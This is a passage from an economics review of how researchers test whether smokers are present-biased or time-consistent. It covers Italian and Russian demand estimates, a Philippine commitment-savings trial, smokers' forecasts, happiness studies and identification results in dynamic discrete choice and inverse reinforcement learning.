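[1 + q(1 − d)(1 + λ)]a(t) = constant + (1 − d)(1 + λ)a(t−1) + q·a(t+1) − {[1 + (1 − d)z]p(t) − (1 − d)p(t−1) − z·p(t+1)}/m.

This equation has the same form as the general specification, with past, current and future prices. The consumption coefficients now have the ratio q/[(1 − d)(1 + λ)], and the price coefficients have the ratio z/(1 − d). When β = 1, both ratios equal δ. When β is below 1 and the good is addictive, the consumption ratio is smaller than the price ratio.

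The same steps give an equation of this form for a naive smoker who keeps breaking her plans. The table shows what a researcher with unlimited data would find.

| Smoker | Ratio of consumption coefficients | Ratio of price coefficients | First ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Consumer A | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.87 |
| Naive smoker with A's tastes and discounting | 0.94 | 1.08 | 0.87 |

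Piccoli and Tiezzi say that their test does not apply to sophisticated smokers, because finding a sophisticated smoker's behaviour means solving a game between her selves. But in this model the test detects both kinds of present bias equally well. Like the 2000 test, it indicates time consistency exactly when q = z(1 + λ). For A the two sides are 0.70 and 0.80, so both tests reject time consistency.

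Comparing the ratios is more practical because it does not require tax rises with different periods of notice. But it relies on the weaker kind of evidence that the enacted-tax study was meant to replace. It assumes that smokers correctly foresee next year's price, and that nothing else links this year's smoking to next year's price or consumption.

### Italian households, 1999 to 2006

Pierani and Tiezzi (2017), in *Rational Addiction and Time Consistency*, estimated the general specification for tobacco in Italy. No Italian survey followed the same smokers over time, so they built a substitute from monthly surveys of household spending. They took people living alone, grouped them by region and by characteristics such as age and employment, and treated each group's average as one person. This gave 4,259 observations. The averages came from different people each month, and those people had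 recorded a single week of purchases rather than how much they smoked.

The coefficients had the signs the theory requires. Those on past and future consumption were 0.483 and 0.461, and those on past and future prices were 0.225 and 0.150. Using five assumed values of d, Pierani and Tiezzi calculated δ once from the future and current price coefficients and once from the current and past price coefficients. They then tested whether the two results agreed. They did not compare the pair of consumption coefficients with the pair of past and future price coefficients.

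| Assumed d | δ from future and current prices | δ from current and past prices | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.711 | 0.571 | 0.140 (0.066) |
| 0.25 | 0.738 | 0.499 | 0.239 (0.078) |
| 0.30 | 0.769 | 0.398 | 0.371 (0.092) |
| 0.35 | 0.806 | 0.259 | 0.547 (0.110) |
| 0.40 | 0.852 | 0.067 | 0.784 (0.130) |

According to the paper's abstract, the test does not reject time consistency. Yet the difference between the two estimates is more than two standard errors from zero in every row. Pierani and Tiezzi acknowledge this but call the results mixed because the estimates' confidence intervals overlap. The overlap is a poor guide here because both estimates come from the same regression, so their errors are related. The standard error of the difference already accounts for this, so by its own criterion the test rejects time consistency.

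But that rejection is not evidence of present bias. When Pierani and Tiezzi add β to their equation, it appears only in the product βδ, so both calculations would give βδ and the difference would be zero however present-biased the smokers were. The same is true of the equation derived from Gruber and Köszegi's solution, where the three price coefficients depend only on m, d and z.

The difference in the table comes from the assumed values of d. With d = 0.1, which the paper did not try, the published coefficients give a δ of 0.67 by both calculations. Three price coefficients are just enough to determine ψ, d and δ, so they cannot also test the model unless d is known from elsewhere. A monthly δ of 0.67 is hard to believe, since it would give well-being a year from now less than 1 percent of the weight of well-being today.

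*Rational Addiction and Time Consistency* (2020), an earlier version of Piccoli and Tiezzi's 2021 article, presents the same comparison of price coefficients and describes it as an adaptation of the test in the 2000 working paper. But the original test compares responses to price rises one and two periods ahead. The adapted version uses prices from the last, current and next periods, so it loses the information that separates A from B.

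The Italian estimates do allow the more useful comparison between consumption and prices. The ratio of the consumption coefficients is 0.95, which is 1.43 times the ratio of the price coefficients, 0.67. Present bias would make this figure less than 1. If the errors in the four coefficients are unrelated, its standard error is about 0.65, so the estimate is compatible with both 1 and the 0.87 expected of A. It provides no evidence of present bias and very little against it.

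### Russian smokers, 2006 to 2018

Piccoli and Tiezzi had much better data, from the Russia Longitudinal Monitoring Survey. Its interviewers ask the same people every year how many cigarettes they smoke a day, and also record prices in local shops. Over the 13 years, the average price of a pack roughly tripled after inflation, from 10.8 to 32.2 rubles, partly because of higher taxes. Average consumption among smokers fell only from 15.4 to 14.3 cigarettes a day.

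The main estimates use 17,387 observations of 4,675 people. They use earlier smoking and past and future prices as instruments, and allow the national level of smoking to differ each year.

| Variable | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's consumption | 0.407 | 0.043 |
| Next year's consumption | 0.399 | 0.046 |
| Last year's price | 0.0309 | 0.0156 |
| This year's price | −0.081 | 0.020 |
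| Next year's price | 0.0306 | 0.0138 |

The consumption coefficients give a δ of 0.98 and the price coefficients give 0.99. The test of whether the two are equal has a p-value of 0.991, so it does not come close to rejecting time consistency. The price coefficients imply a discount rate of 1.2 percent a year, which is far more believable than most earlier estimates.

A p-value this high means that the two ratios are almost equal in this sample, but not that the study measured them precisely. The coefficients on last year's and next year's prices are each only about twice their standard errors, and dividing one uncertain number by another increases the uncertainty.

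The published results allow a rough estimate of the comparison's precision. The ratio of consumption coefficients divided by the ratio of price coefficients is 0.991, which is 0.009 below the value of 1 expected under time consistency. For a gap of 0.009 to produce a p-value of 0.991, the standard error must be about 0.8. Assuming that the errors in the four coefficients are unrelated gives about 0.7.

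With a standard error of 0.8, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 2.6. Present-biased smokers like A would produce a value of 0.87, well inside that interval. The observed result is only about 1 percent more likely if Russian smokers are time-consistent than if they are like A, so it gives almost no reason to prefer one model to the other.

Piccoli and Tiezzi also use 0.991 as an upper limit on β. In their equation, the consumption ratio divided by the price ratio is (βr + k)/(r + k), which is always at least as large as β. How far β lies below this value depends on the strength of craving relative to k, which the estimates do not identify, so they set no lower limit on β. Even perfect data would give an upper limit of 0.87 for A, whose β is 0.7. The Russian estimates therefore do not show that β is close to 0.991. Because the standard error applies to the upper limit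 too, they do not show that β is below 1 either.

They suggest that a government could use this ceiling to calculate the lowest tax that present bias would justify. The idea is sound if the ceiling is precise. With a β of 0.991, smokers would ignore slightly less than 1 percent of the future harm, or about 27 cents of the $30.45 of harm a pack does. But the Russian data are too imprecise to distinguish that amount from zero.

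The result also depends on the estimation method. Piccoli and Tiezzi report four versions that use instruments, with different sets of instruments and control variables. The effects of last year's and next year's prices are both clearly positive only in their preferred version. In the other three, the coefficients on next year's price are −0.005, −0.008 and 0.003, none of them significantly different from zero. The first two imply a negative δ, which makes no sense in either model. The preferred version passes the paper's statistical checks on its instruments, which is a reason to choose it, but its price coefficients are not firmly established.

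Two features of the sample may also hide present bias. First, the equation requires three consecutive years of positive consumption, so the sample excludes people once they quit, along with much of the evidence of attempts that succeeded for a while and then failed. Second, the data are yearly, and as Gruber and Köszegi point out, the quasi-hyperbolic model allows no self-control problem within a single period. A smoker who puts off quitting from week to week may therefore look consistent in data that show only how much she smoked each year.

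### Estimating β from a fuller model

Some economists have tried to estimate β itself. Piccoli and Tiezzi cite a 2010 study by Matthew Levy, *An Empirical Analysis of Biases in Cigarette Addiction*, which estimates the degree of present bias in a model based on O'Donoghue and Rabin's version of rational addiction. They also cite a 2019 study by Frank Chaloupka and colleagues, which models the decision to quit and allows for present bias, naivety about that bias, and projection bias. People with projection bias tend to expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones.

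A model of this kind can produce a value for β, where the demand equation gives only an upper limit, but the researcher has to add something to the data on prices and consumption. The researcher might fix δ in advance, assume a particular relation between craving and pleasure, or use other data, such as what smokers expect to do. The two smokers with β of 0.7 and 0.8 respond identically to every price change, so a researcher who sees only those responses can choose between the two values only by making an assumption about tastes or patience.

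## 2001 onward: evidence from commitment, forecasts and well-being

Records of smoking and prices show what smokers did, but rational addiction and present bias differ in what they imply smokers had wanted to do beforehand. Economists have therefore also studied whether smokers pay to restrain themselves, whether they predict their own smoking correctly, and whether higher cigarette taxes make them happier.

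### Quitting aids and self-control devices

Gruber and Köszegi distinguish two things a smoker might buy to help her stop. A quitting aid, such as a nicotine patch, makes not smoking less unpleasant, while a self-control device, such as a fine for smoking, makes smoking less attractive. Any smoker might want a quitting aid, but a time-consistent smoker has no use for a self-control device, since it only worsens an option she is already free to refuse.

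The cigarette in the earlier example gives 8 units of pleasure now and does 10 units of harm one period later. The impatient time-consistent smoker (δ = 0.7) values it at 1, so she smokes. If a patch made abstaining worth 2, she would stop and be better off by 1. A fine of 2 for smoking, due one period later, would also make her stop, but she would never agree to it because she would lose the 1 she gets from smoking.

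The present-biased smoker (β = 0.7, δ = 1) resolves the evening before not to smoke this cigarette. If she is sophisticated, she welcomes the fine because it makes her keep her resolution, but if she is naive, she sees no reason to sign up for it.

Gruber and Köszegi found many self-control devices in the medical literature on quitting. Smokers bet with friends that they would stop, or told people about the decision so that smoking would be embarrassing. In one study, they tore up a dollar bill for each cigarette above a daily limit, which they gradually lowered. These devices suggest present bias, but friends who know about an attempt can also offer encouragement, which is a quitting aid rather than a self-control device. Punishments recommended by clinics and self-help books show what experts think works, and are only indirect evidence of what smokers would choose. A better test is to offer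 ordinary smokers a device that puts their own money at risk.

### A savings account that smokers could lose

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, ran such a test with a bank on Mindanao in the Philippines. In 2006 and 2007, the bank's staff recruited 2,000 smokers in the street. They offered a randomly chosen 781 a contract, gave 603 others pictures of the damage smoking does, and gave the remaining 616 only the leaflets that everyone received.

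A smoker who signed the contract opened an account with at least 50 pesos, about one dollar. For six months she could add money but not withdraw it, and the account paid no interest. She was then due to take a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned all her money if she passed and gave it to charity if she failed or didn't take the test. Most of the smokers were also offered a weekly visit from someone who collected deposits.

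Of the 781 smokers, 83 (11 percent) signed. By the end they had put an average of about 550 pesos at risk, roughly a fifth of a month's income and about as much as they would have spent on cigarettes in that time. The six-month test was easy to cheat, because the bank arranged it weeks ahead and a few days without cigarettes could be enough. Giné and colleagues therefore rely more on a surprise test a year after the offer, when no deposits were at stake. Smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, of whom 9 to 15 percent passed. The ranges are wide because only 58 percent of the sample took the test.

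The signers cannot account for the whole effect. Even 3.4 points amounts to about 27 extra quitters among 781 people, but only 21 signers passed the one-year test, and some of them would have quit anyway. Giné and colleagues suggest that the offer may have encouraged some people who turned it down. Chance may also have inflated the estimate, which has a standard error of 1.8 points.

Eighty-three people volunteered to be fined for smoking, which is more useful for choosing between the models than the fine's effect on quitting. A time-consistent smoker would also smoke less if she were fined for it, but she would not volunteer for the fine.

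A defender of time consistency could reply that smokers who signed up wanted the savings service and put up with the penalty. One man told an interviewer that he had signed up to save for his wife's medicine. Twelve percent signed when the offer included weekly collection, compared with 4 percent when it did not. The collection visits may also have helped smokers quit by providing regular encouragement. A smoker who was already sure she would quit could expect to lose only the interest. Before hearing the offer, 74 percent of those who later signed said they would quit within six months, compared with 48 percent of those who later declined.

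The weakness of this explanation is that a person who only wants to save does better with an account that cannot confiscate her money. But the trial had no group that was offered the same account and the same visits without the penalty, so it cannot show how many people the penalty attracted. There is a little further evidence in the signers' habits. Before the offer, 66 percent of them said they avoided places that made them want to smoke, compared with 51 percent of those who declined. Sophisticated smokers would do this, but the difference becomes weaker once other characteristics are taken into account. (Karlan was president of a company offering commitment contracts online, and Zinman was one of its advisers, as the article discloses.)

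At six months, 54 of the 83 signers did not pass, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they understood their own weakness perfectly. Partial naivety would explain it. Suppose the present-biased smoker believes that her future β will be 0.75, when it will really be 0.7. Without a deposit, she expects to smoke tomorrow, because 8 − 0.75 × 10 = 0.5. If she stands to lose a deposit of 1 one period after smoking, she forecasts 8 − 0.75 × 11 = −0.25 and expects to abstain. But when tomorrow comes, the cigarette is worth 8 − 0.7 × 11 = 0.3 to her, so she smokes and loses the deposit. The contract has made her worse off.

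The deposits are consistent with this explanation. People who passed had deposited an average of 1,080 pesos, compared with 277 for those who failed. But smokers chose how much to deposit, and those who were already succeeding had less reason to limit their deposits, so the larger deposits may not have caused the success.

### Refusing to sign, and paying to avoid temptation

The other 89 percent, who turned the contract down, were not necessarily time-consistent. Naive smokers also refuse, because they expect to stop without help. A sophisticated smoker may refuse if she doubts that the deposit she can afford would make her quit, or if she does not trust a stranger from a bank. If every smoker were present-biased and nine in ten were naive, take-up would still be about 10 percent. Refusals are therefore weak evidence about which model is right.

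Signing is more informative, but present bias is not the only reason a person might want fewer options. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a model in which temptation is itself unpleasant. A person in their model values a set of options at

max(u + v) − max(v),

where u is how good an option is in her considered view, v is how tempting it is, and each maximum is taken over everything available. She chooses the option with the highest u + v, and she suffers from the pull of the most tempting one.

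Let abstaining have u = 0 and v = 0, and smoking have u = −2 and v = 3. With cigarettes in the house, u + v is 1 for smoking and 0 for abstaining, so she smokes, and the set is worth 1 − 3 = −2 to her. With none in the house, it is worth 0. She would therefore give up as much as 2 units of utility to have the cigarettes removed. Yet she predicts her own behaviour correctly and ranks the situations she might face consistently.

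If v were only 1, she would resist the cigarette, but the set would still be worth −1 because resisting is unpleasant. She would therefore pay to get rid of a cigarette she wasn't going to smoke. A sophisticated present-biased smoker would not, since an option she will refuse does her no harm. Researchers could tell the two apart if they could find out what people would have done without the commitment device.

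Temptation explains why a smoker would throw her cigarettes away better than it explains why she would sign the bank's contract, which left cigarettes on sale. With v = 3, suppose that smoking would also cost her a deposit of 2. The u of smoking falls to −4, so she abstains, but the temptation is as strong as before. Her situation is now worth 0 − 3 = −3, which is worse than when she smoked. She would sign only if the thought of losing the deposit made the cigarette less tempting.

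### Smokers' predictions about themselves

A time-consistent smoker who knows her own tastes will predict her smoking correctly on average. So will a sophisticated present-biased smoker, even though she dislikes what she predicts. A naive smoker will expect to smoke less than she does. Forecasts can therefore identify naive smokers but cannot distinguish sophisticated smokers from time-consistent ones.

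The best-known figures come from a 1994 report by the US Department of Health and Human Services. Among high-school seniors who smoked, 56 percent said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 percent had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, forecasts did not predict who would quit. In this group, 74 percent of the students who had expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72 percent of those who had expected to continue.

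The first comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each student says whatever she thinks is more likely. A student who gives herself a 55 percent chance of quitting will say that she won't be smoking, and she will be wrong 45 percent of the time without being biased. If 56 percent of students think they will probably quit, and their beliefs are accurate on average, at least half of that group must quit, which is 28 percent of all the students. A quit rate of 31 percent is just above this minimum. (Gruber and Köszegi's wording could also mean that 31 percent of the optimistic group quit, which accurate beliefs could not explain.)

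The pack-a-day smokers provide better evidence. Only 26 percent of those who expected to stop had done so, far fewer than half, so as a group they were too optimistic.

Gruber and Köszegi knew of no similar forecasts by adults, but the Philippine trial contains some. In its control group, 56 percent of smokers said at the start that they would quit within six months. In the largest wave of the trial, which included most of the control group, between 9 and 13 percent of control smokers passed the test at six months and between 9 and 14 percent after a year. Even if those who predicted quitting meant only that it was the likelier outcome, at least half of them, or 28 percent of the group, should have quit. The gap is large, although some smokers may have told the bank's staff what they thought sounded best, since they earned nothing for accuracy.

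### Learning how addictive cigarettes are

A time-consistent person can also end up smoking more than she expected. Athanasios Orphanides and David Zervos proposed in 1995 that people differ in how easily they become addicted and find out only by trying. Smoking a few cigarettes can then be a reasonable gamble. Most people who take it come to no harm, but some learn they are prone to addiction only once they are addicted, and wish they had never started.

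This accounts well for regret. It also explains why eight in ten American smokers say they would like to quit, a figure Gruber and Köszegi cite, if these smokers mean that they wish they were not addicted. But learning alone does not make a whole group too optimistic. If young people's beliefs about the odds were right on average, those who turned out to be more easily addicted than they had expected would be balanced by those who turned out to be less so. To explain the pack-a-day students, we must also assume that young people generally underestimate how addictive cigarettes are. Gruber wrote in Regulation that they greatly underestimate the addiction, though they may even overestimate the health risks.

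Under the learning account, these mistakes should shrink with experience, whereas a naive smoker can keep making them, so adults are more informative than students. In 1993, 38 million of America's 46 million smokers had tried to quit. The average smoker tried once every eight and a half months, and 54 percent of serious attempts failed within a week. Gruber and Köszegi accept that time-consistent smokers might try repeatedly to learn how hard quitting is, or in the hope of finding a time when it is easy. But they find it implausible that smokers would learn so slowly or that their circumstances would vary so much.

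(The Regulation article says that over 80 percent of smokers try to quit in a typical year. That seems too high. Giné and colleagues cite a survey in which 46 percent of American smokers made a serious attempt in 1993–1994, and under 6 percent managed a month or more without smoking.)

Failed attempts are weaker evidence than this reply suggests. If an attempt causes 1 unit of discomfort and lasting success brings 50 units of benefit, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 2 percent. A smoker who understood this could fail repeatedly without being surprised. Forecasts that kept turning out to be wrong would count against her being time-consistent and well informed.

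The Philippine smokers are closer to meeting that description. They were 37 years old on average and smoked about 14 cigarettes a day, and nearly half of the control group had tried to stop in the previous year. Despite plenty of chances to learn how hard quitting was for them, the group was still far too optimistic. This favours a lasting bias over slow learning, though overconfidence or projection bias would produce the same excess optimism as naivety about β. Also, nobody asked the same person for forecasts over many years to see whether the forecasts improved.

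### Asking for a forecast and a price

*Estimating Biased Beliefs in Cigarette Smoking Cessation* (Levy and White, 2017) describes a trial that ran from March to June 2017. The 2019 study by Chaloupka and colleagues is based on the same trial. Smokers could earn money each week for not smoking, and saliva tests checked whether they had smoked. The smokers predicted how they would respond to the payments, and also said how much the chance to earn such payments on future dates was worth to them.

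The behaviour, the prediction and the valuation can together separate all three types of smoker. Suppose the pleasure of smoking varies from week to week and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 20, while the harm is always 10 and arrives later. A smoker with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 smokes whenever the pleasure exceeds 7, so she abstains in 35 percent of weeks. With a payment of 2 for abstaining, which also arrives later, she smokes only if the pleasure exceeds 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, so she abstains in 42 percent of weeks. A time-consistent smoker with δ = 1 would abstain in 50 percent of weeks without the payment and 60 percent with it.

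Suppose each smoker says in advance what the offer is worth to her. The time-consistent smoker values it at the payment times the average of her chances of abstaining with and without it, which is 2 × 0.55 = 1.10. This is less than the expected payment of 1.20 because she gives up some pleasure in the extra weeks when she abstains. The same calculation gives 2 × 0.385 = 0.77 for the sophisticated smoker, but she values the offer at 1.00 because it also makes her abstain in some weeks when she would otherwise have smoked against her own wishes.

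| | Time-consistent | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted abstinence with the payment | 60% | 60% | 42% |
| Actual abstinence with the payment | 60% | 42% | 42% |
| Value implied by her own predictions | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.77 |
| Value she puts on the offer | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

This method identifies a naive smoker because she abstains less than she predicted, and a sophisticated smoker because she values the offer at more than her own predictions justify. Unlike the take-up of a contract, it measures how strongly she wants to be restrained, and she doesn't have to risk any savings. But it relies on smokers stating probabilities and values carefully, and careless answers could easily hide the gap of 0.23 in the example.

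### Whether taxes make smokers happier

A cigarette tax penalizes smoking whether or not smokers choose to be penalized. In Gruber and Köszegi's analysis of the optimal tax, it can benefit a sophisticated smoker but not a time-consistent one, ignoring how the government uses the revenue. A naive smoker may also gain in the long run, but she will see the tax as a loss when it is announced because she believes she needs no help.

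In *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, Gruber and Mullainathan (2002) tested this with surveys that asked people how happy they were. The American survey covered 1973 to 1998 and offered three answers: very happy, pretty happy and not too happy. The Canadian data came from seven surveys between 1985 and 1998. States and provinces had changed their taxes at different times, so the researchers could compare the same place under different taxes.

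Gruber and Mullainathan used characteristics such as age, sex, education and income to estimate how likely each person was to smoke. They then tested whether a tax rise changed the happiness of likely smokers relative to unlikely smokers. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone in a state equally, such as a local boom. They used predicted rather than actual smoking because a tax changes who smokes, and people who quit because of it are among those it should help.

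In both the United States and Canada, likely smokers became less unhappy when cigarette taxes rose. In the United States, each extra cent of tax lowered a likely smoker's chance of being in the unhappiest group by 0.156 percentage points, relative to a likely non-smoker's. In Canada, the figure was 0.048 points. The results held after allowing for separate trends for each state and for likely smokers. Taxes on petrol and beer did not have the same effect, which suggests that likely smokers were not simply benefiting from the extra public spending.

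The size of the effect is hard to believe. By these estimates, an American tax of 50 cents a pack would eliminate the difference in unhappiness between smokers and non-smokers, and would improve a smoker's happiness as much as moving from the poorest quarter of households to the richest. Gruber and Mullainathan also calculate that cutting smoking by 60 percent would eliminate unhappiness among American smokers. They call the effects large but think them plausible, given how much damage smoking does, and they warn that the comparison with income may understate the value of income.

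But present bias cannot explain an effect this large. In Gruber and Kőszegi's 2004 estimates, even with present bias as strong as β = 0.6, a one-dollar tax was worth only 3.6 percent of income to the poorest quarter. Either happiness surveys exaggerate the benefit or something else was making likely smokers happier in places where taxes rose.

It also matters whether people who say they are happy are reporting how they feel now or how they see their whole future. Gruber and Mullainathan argue that the direction of the effect is informative in both cases. But an impatient time-consistent smoker can feel better after a tax that she was right, by her own standards, to oppose. The smoker with δ = 0.7 who smokes every period gets 8 units of pleasure from today's cigarette and suffers 10 units of harm from the last one, so her well-being is −2 each period. If a tax makes her stop, her well-being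 falls to −10 for one period and then stays at 0, so she will be happier if surveyed a year later. Gruber and Mullainathan considered such long-run effects and the benefit to smokers' families as rival explanations, and concluded that their findings fitted neither.

Later evidence from Europe points the other way. *Smoking bans, cigarette prices and life satisfaction* also compares people who are more and less likely to smoke, using data from 40 European countries and regions between 1990 and 2011. It finds that higher cigarette prices reduce likely smokers' life satisfaction. Smoking bans have little effect on life satisfaction overall, but they increase it among smokers who would like to quit.

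The price result is what one would expect of time-consistent smokers, but it doesn't rule out self-control problems. Naive smokers would also dislike a higher price, as would smokers who ignore prices during a craving. Such smokers could still benefit from a ban that keeps them away from other people's cigarettes. But a time-consistent smoker who was trying to quit might welcome a ban too, because it makes abstaining easier as well as making smoking harder.

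The American and Canadian study has the advantage of using taxes instead of prices. But neither study was an experiment, and they found opposite results for the cost of cigarettes, so the happiness data do not support one model over the other. Gruber wrote in *Regulation* that his study was not an ideal experimental evaluation.

The table shows what each type of smoker would do, for a good as addictive as cigarettes. It assumes that smokers know their own tastes and that temptation is not unpleasant in itself. A time-consistent smoker who doesn't know her own tastes can also make bad forecasts, and one who finds temptation itself unpleasant can also pay to have cigarettes taken away.

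| Observation | Time-consistent | Naive | Sophisticated | Which types it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts back before an announced price rise | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Buys a quitting aid | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | None |
| Accepts a penalty for her own smoking, with no other benefit | No | No | Yes, if it is large enough to work | Sophisticated from the other two |
| Refuses such a penalty | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | None reliably |
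| Tries to quit and fails | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | None, unless her forecast is known |
| Smokes more than she predicted, on average | No | Yes | No | Naive from the other two |
| Values a future reward for abstaining above what her own predictions imply | No | No | Yes | Sophisticated from the other two |
| Favours a future cigarette tax for her own sake | No | No | Yes, if it is not too high | Sophisticated from the other two |
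| Reports being happier some years after a tax rise | Only if she is impatient | Possibly | Possibly | Patient time-consistent from the other two |

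## 2002 to 2025: general results on inferring rewards and discounting from choices

Inferring present bias from records of smoking is one case of a wider problem. An observer sees what a person chooses and wants to know what she values and how she weighs the future, but many combinations of the two lead to the same choices. Econometricians study it with models of dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers in both fields have worked out how much an observer could learn from unlimited data on choices.

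### Two names for almost the same model

In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person picks one of a few actions each period. Her payoff depends on the action and on her current state x, which for a smoker would include her addictive stock and the price of cigarettes. The action also affects which state she will be in next. The payoff from action i is u_i(x) + ε_i, where ε_i is a random shock to her tastes that she sees and the researcher does not. She takes the action with the highest v_i(x) + ε_i, where v_i(x) is u_i(x) plus the discounted value of everything she expects to follow. Researchers usually assume that the shocks have a particular distribution, the type 1 extreme value distribution, because the probability of choosing action i then has a simple form:

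exp(v_i(x)) / [the sum of exp(v_j(x)) over all actions j].

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer starts from a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, and looks for a reward function that would produce it. To do this she needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how people turn rewards into actions. One of the most common is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of action a in state s is proportional to

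exp(Q*(s,a)/T).

Here Q*(s,a) is the reward from taking action a now plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards. The higher the temperature T, the more often the person takes a worse action. Computer scientists often write 1/T as β, which is unrelated to the β used for present bias. With T = 1, this is the economists' formula with Q* in place of v.

The models differ a little in how they treat the future. Suppose a person will choose next period between actions worth 1 and 0 before any shock. In the economists' model she expects ln(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31, apart from a constant, because she will take the second action only when a shock makes it better. In the Boltzmann model she expects 1, as if she were certain to take the better action. An economist assumes that a person who takes the less usual action had a good reason that day, while a computer scientist can treat the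 same choice as a mistake. But in both models, choices depend only on the differences between the values of the actions in each state, and most of the results that follow depend on this.

### Why the discount factor and the rewards cannot both be recovered

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly what is missing from data on choices when people discount exponentially. They make four assumptions:

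- Utility is the sum of a part that depends on the observed state and a random shock.
- People know the true probabilities of moving from one state to another.
- Shocks in different periods are unrelated, given the observed state and the choice.
- The number of observable states is finite.

Utility can otherwise depend on the state in any way at all. The researcher sees people's states and choices in two periods.

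Suppose the researcher also fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the value of one reference action in every state in both periods. Magnac and Thesmar prove that exactly one set of utilities for the other actions then fits the data (their Proposition 2). This holds however she fixes them, so she cannot learn from the data whether she fixed them correctly. She can even set the discount factor to zero and explain every choice as that of someone who never thinks ahead. John Rust had already shown that such models are not identified, and Magnac and Thesmar showed how far they are from being identified.

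An example with smokers shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a group of people with the same tastes, none yet addicted, choose whether to smoke this year and then choose again next year, which is the last year that matters. This year, 60 percent smoke. Next year, 80 percent of this year's smokers and 30 percent of the others smoke. A researcher wants to know how much these people enjoyed smoking in the first year, compared with not smoking.

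With extreme value shocks, the value of entering a year in a given state is the value of abstaining in that state minus the logarithm of the share who abstain. If abstaining has a value of 0 for a person who is not addicted, entering next year without an addiction has a value of −ln 0.7 = 0.36. If withdrawal makes the value of abstaining −w for an addicted person, entering next year addicted has a value of −ln 0.2 − w = 1.61 − w. The log odds of smoking this year, ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, equal the first-year utility of smoking plus δ times the difference between the addicted and unaddicted values, 1.25 − w. The table gives the first-year utility that the researcher would infer.

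| Assumed δ | No withdrawal cost (w = 0) | Withdrawal cost of 3 (w = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | −0.22 | 1.28 |
| 0.95 | −0.78 | 2.07 |

All six answers fit the data perfectly. In the bottom left cell, people dislike their first year of smoking but put up with it because addiction will make later cigarettes more enjoyable. In the bottom right cell, they enjoy smoking so much that they accept a harmful addiction.

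Economists often set the utility of the reference action to zero in every state, as in the column without withdrawal. Choices alone cannot refute this assumption, but it is strange for an addictive good. If the reference action is abstaining, the assumption implies that a former heavy smoker who abstains is exactly as well off in that period as someone who never smoked. Schneider points out in *Identification of Time Preferences* that it can also distort predictions of how people would respond to some new policies.

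Researchers often rely on knowing that an action is permanent, as quitting would be if nobody ever relapsed, or on knowing the date of a person's last decision. Magnac and Thesmar show that neither fact determines the missing quantities. They also show that more is undetermined if people differ in lasting ways that the researcher does not observe. In the example, the 80 percent might have smoked again because they had always liked cigarettes more than the others did, rather than because the first year had addicted them.

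### How news about the future helps

A researcher can learn how much people care about the future if she finds a variable that changes their prospects without changing their payoffs today. Suppose two people face the same payoffs today but have different prospects. If neither cares about the future, they will make the same choices on average. The more they care, the more their choices will differ. Econometricians use the term "exclusion restriction" for the assumption that a variable does not affect today's payoffs.

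An announced price rise is such a variable. Suppose the government tells half of the people in the example, in the first year, that cigarettes will cost more in the second. In this half, 60 percent of first-year smokers smoke again in the second year, and 15 percent of first-year nonsmokers smoke. The difference in value between entering the second year addicted and entering it unaddicted falls from 1.25 − w to 0.75 − w. In the first year, 49 percent of those who heard the news smoke, so the log odds of smoking are −0.04 instead of 0.41. The discount factor is the change in the log odds divided by the change in future value, or about 0.45/0.50, which is 0.89 when calculated from unrounded figures. The researcher does not need to know the withdrawal cost, w, because it is the same with and without the news.

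Magnac and Thesmar prove that one restriction of this type is enough to determine the discount factor, as long as the variable changes the difference in future values (Proposition 4). A researcher with several such variables can test her assumptions by checking that the resulting estimates agree. The restriction is demanding. It applies to the value of taking an action today, taking the reference action next period and choosing freely after that, compared with taking the reference action in both periods. In the two-year example, news about prices satisfies it. A permanent price rise would usually violate it if there were a third year and the addiction could outlast a year without cigarettes, because smoking in the first year would still affect how much people wanted expensive cigarettes in the third.

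Later work therefore often restricts only today's utility, which news about prices does not change, however long addiction lasts. According to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025), this weaker assumption narrows the discount factor to a set of values, not necessarily a single one.

Schneider proposes using variation in how likely a person is to lose her freedom to choose instead. A smoker who may have to spend next month in a hospital where she cannot smoke has less reason to think about how today's cigarettes will affect next month's decision. Schneider shows that if people's chances of losing this freedom differ for reasons unrelated to their tastes, the researcher can infer the discount factor from their choices without fixing the utility of a reference action.

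None of this separates present bias from impatience in the two-year example, where 0.89 is an estimate of the product βδ. Separating them requires choices that depend on at least two future periods, as in Gruber and Köszegi's comparison of price rises one and two periods away.

### The attempt to identify present bias and naivety

Economists had estimated dynamic models with present bias before anyone showed that choices could reveal it. The introduction to Fang and Wang's (2010) working paper, *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, lists several such studies. In one, Hanming Fang and Dan Silverman estimated β at 0.338 and δ at 0.88 for never-married mothers deciding whether to work or claim welfare. These estimates often depended on the mathematical form the researchers chose for utility. Fang and Wang also mention a study of smoking and heavy drinking among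 men in late middle age, which found that a forward-looking model fitted the data better than a myopic one. That study assumed exponential discounting, so, like the early price tests, it compared foresight with myopia without testing time consistency.

Fang and Wang wanted to estimate three numbers without assuming a form for utility. These were β, δ and the β that a person expects her future selves to have, here called b. A sophisticated person has b = β, and a completely naive person has b = 1. Their model has an infinite horizon and a finite number of observable states. It assumes that:

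- the random shocks add to utility, have the extreme value distribution and are unrelated over time;
- people know how likely each future state is;
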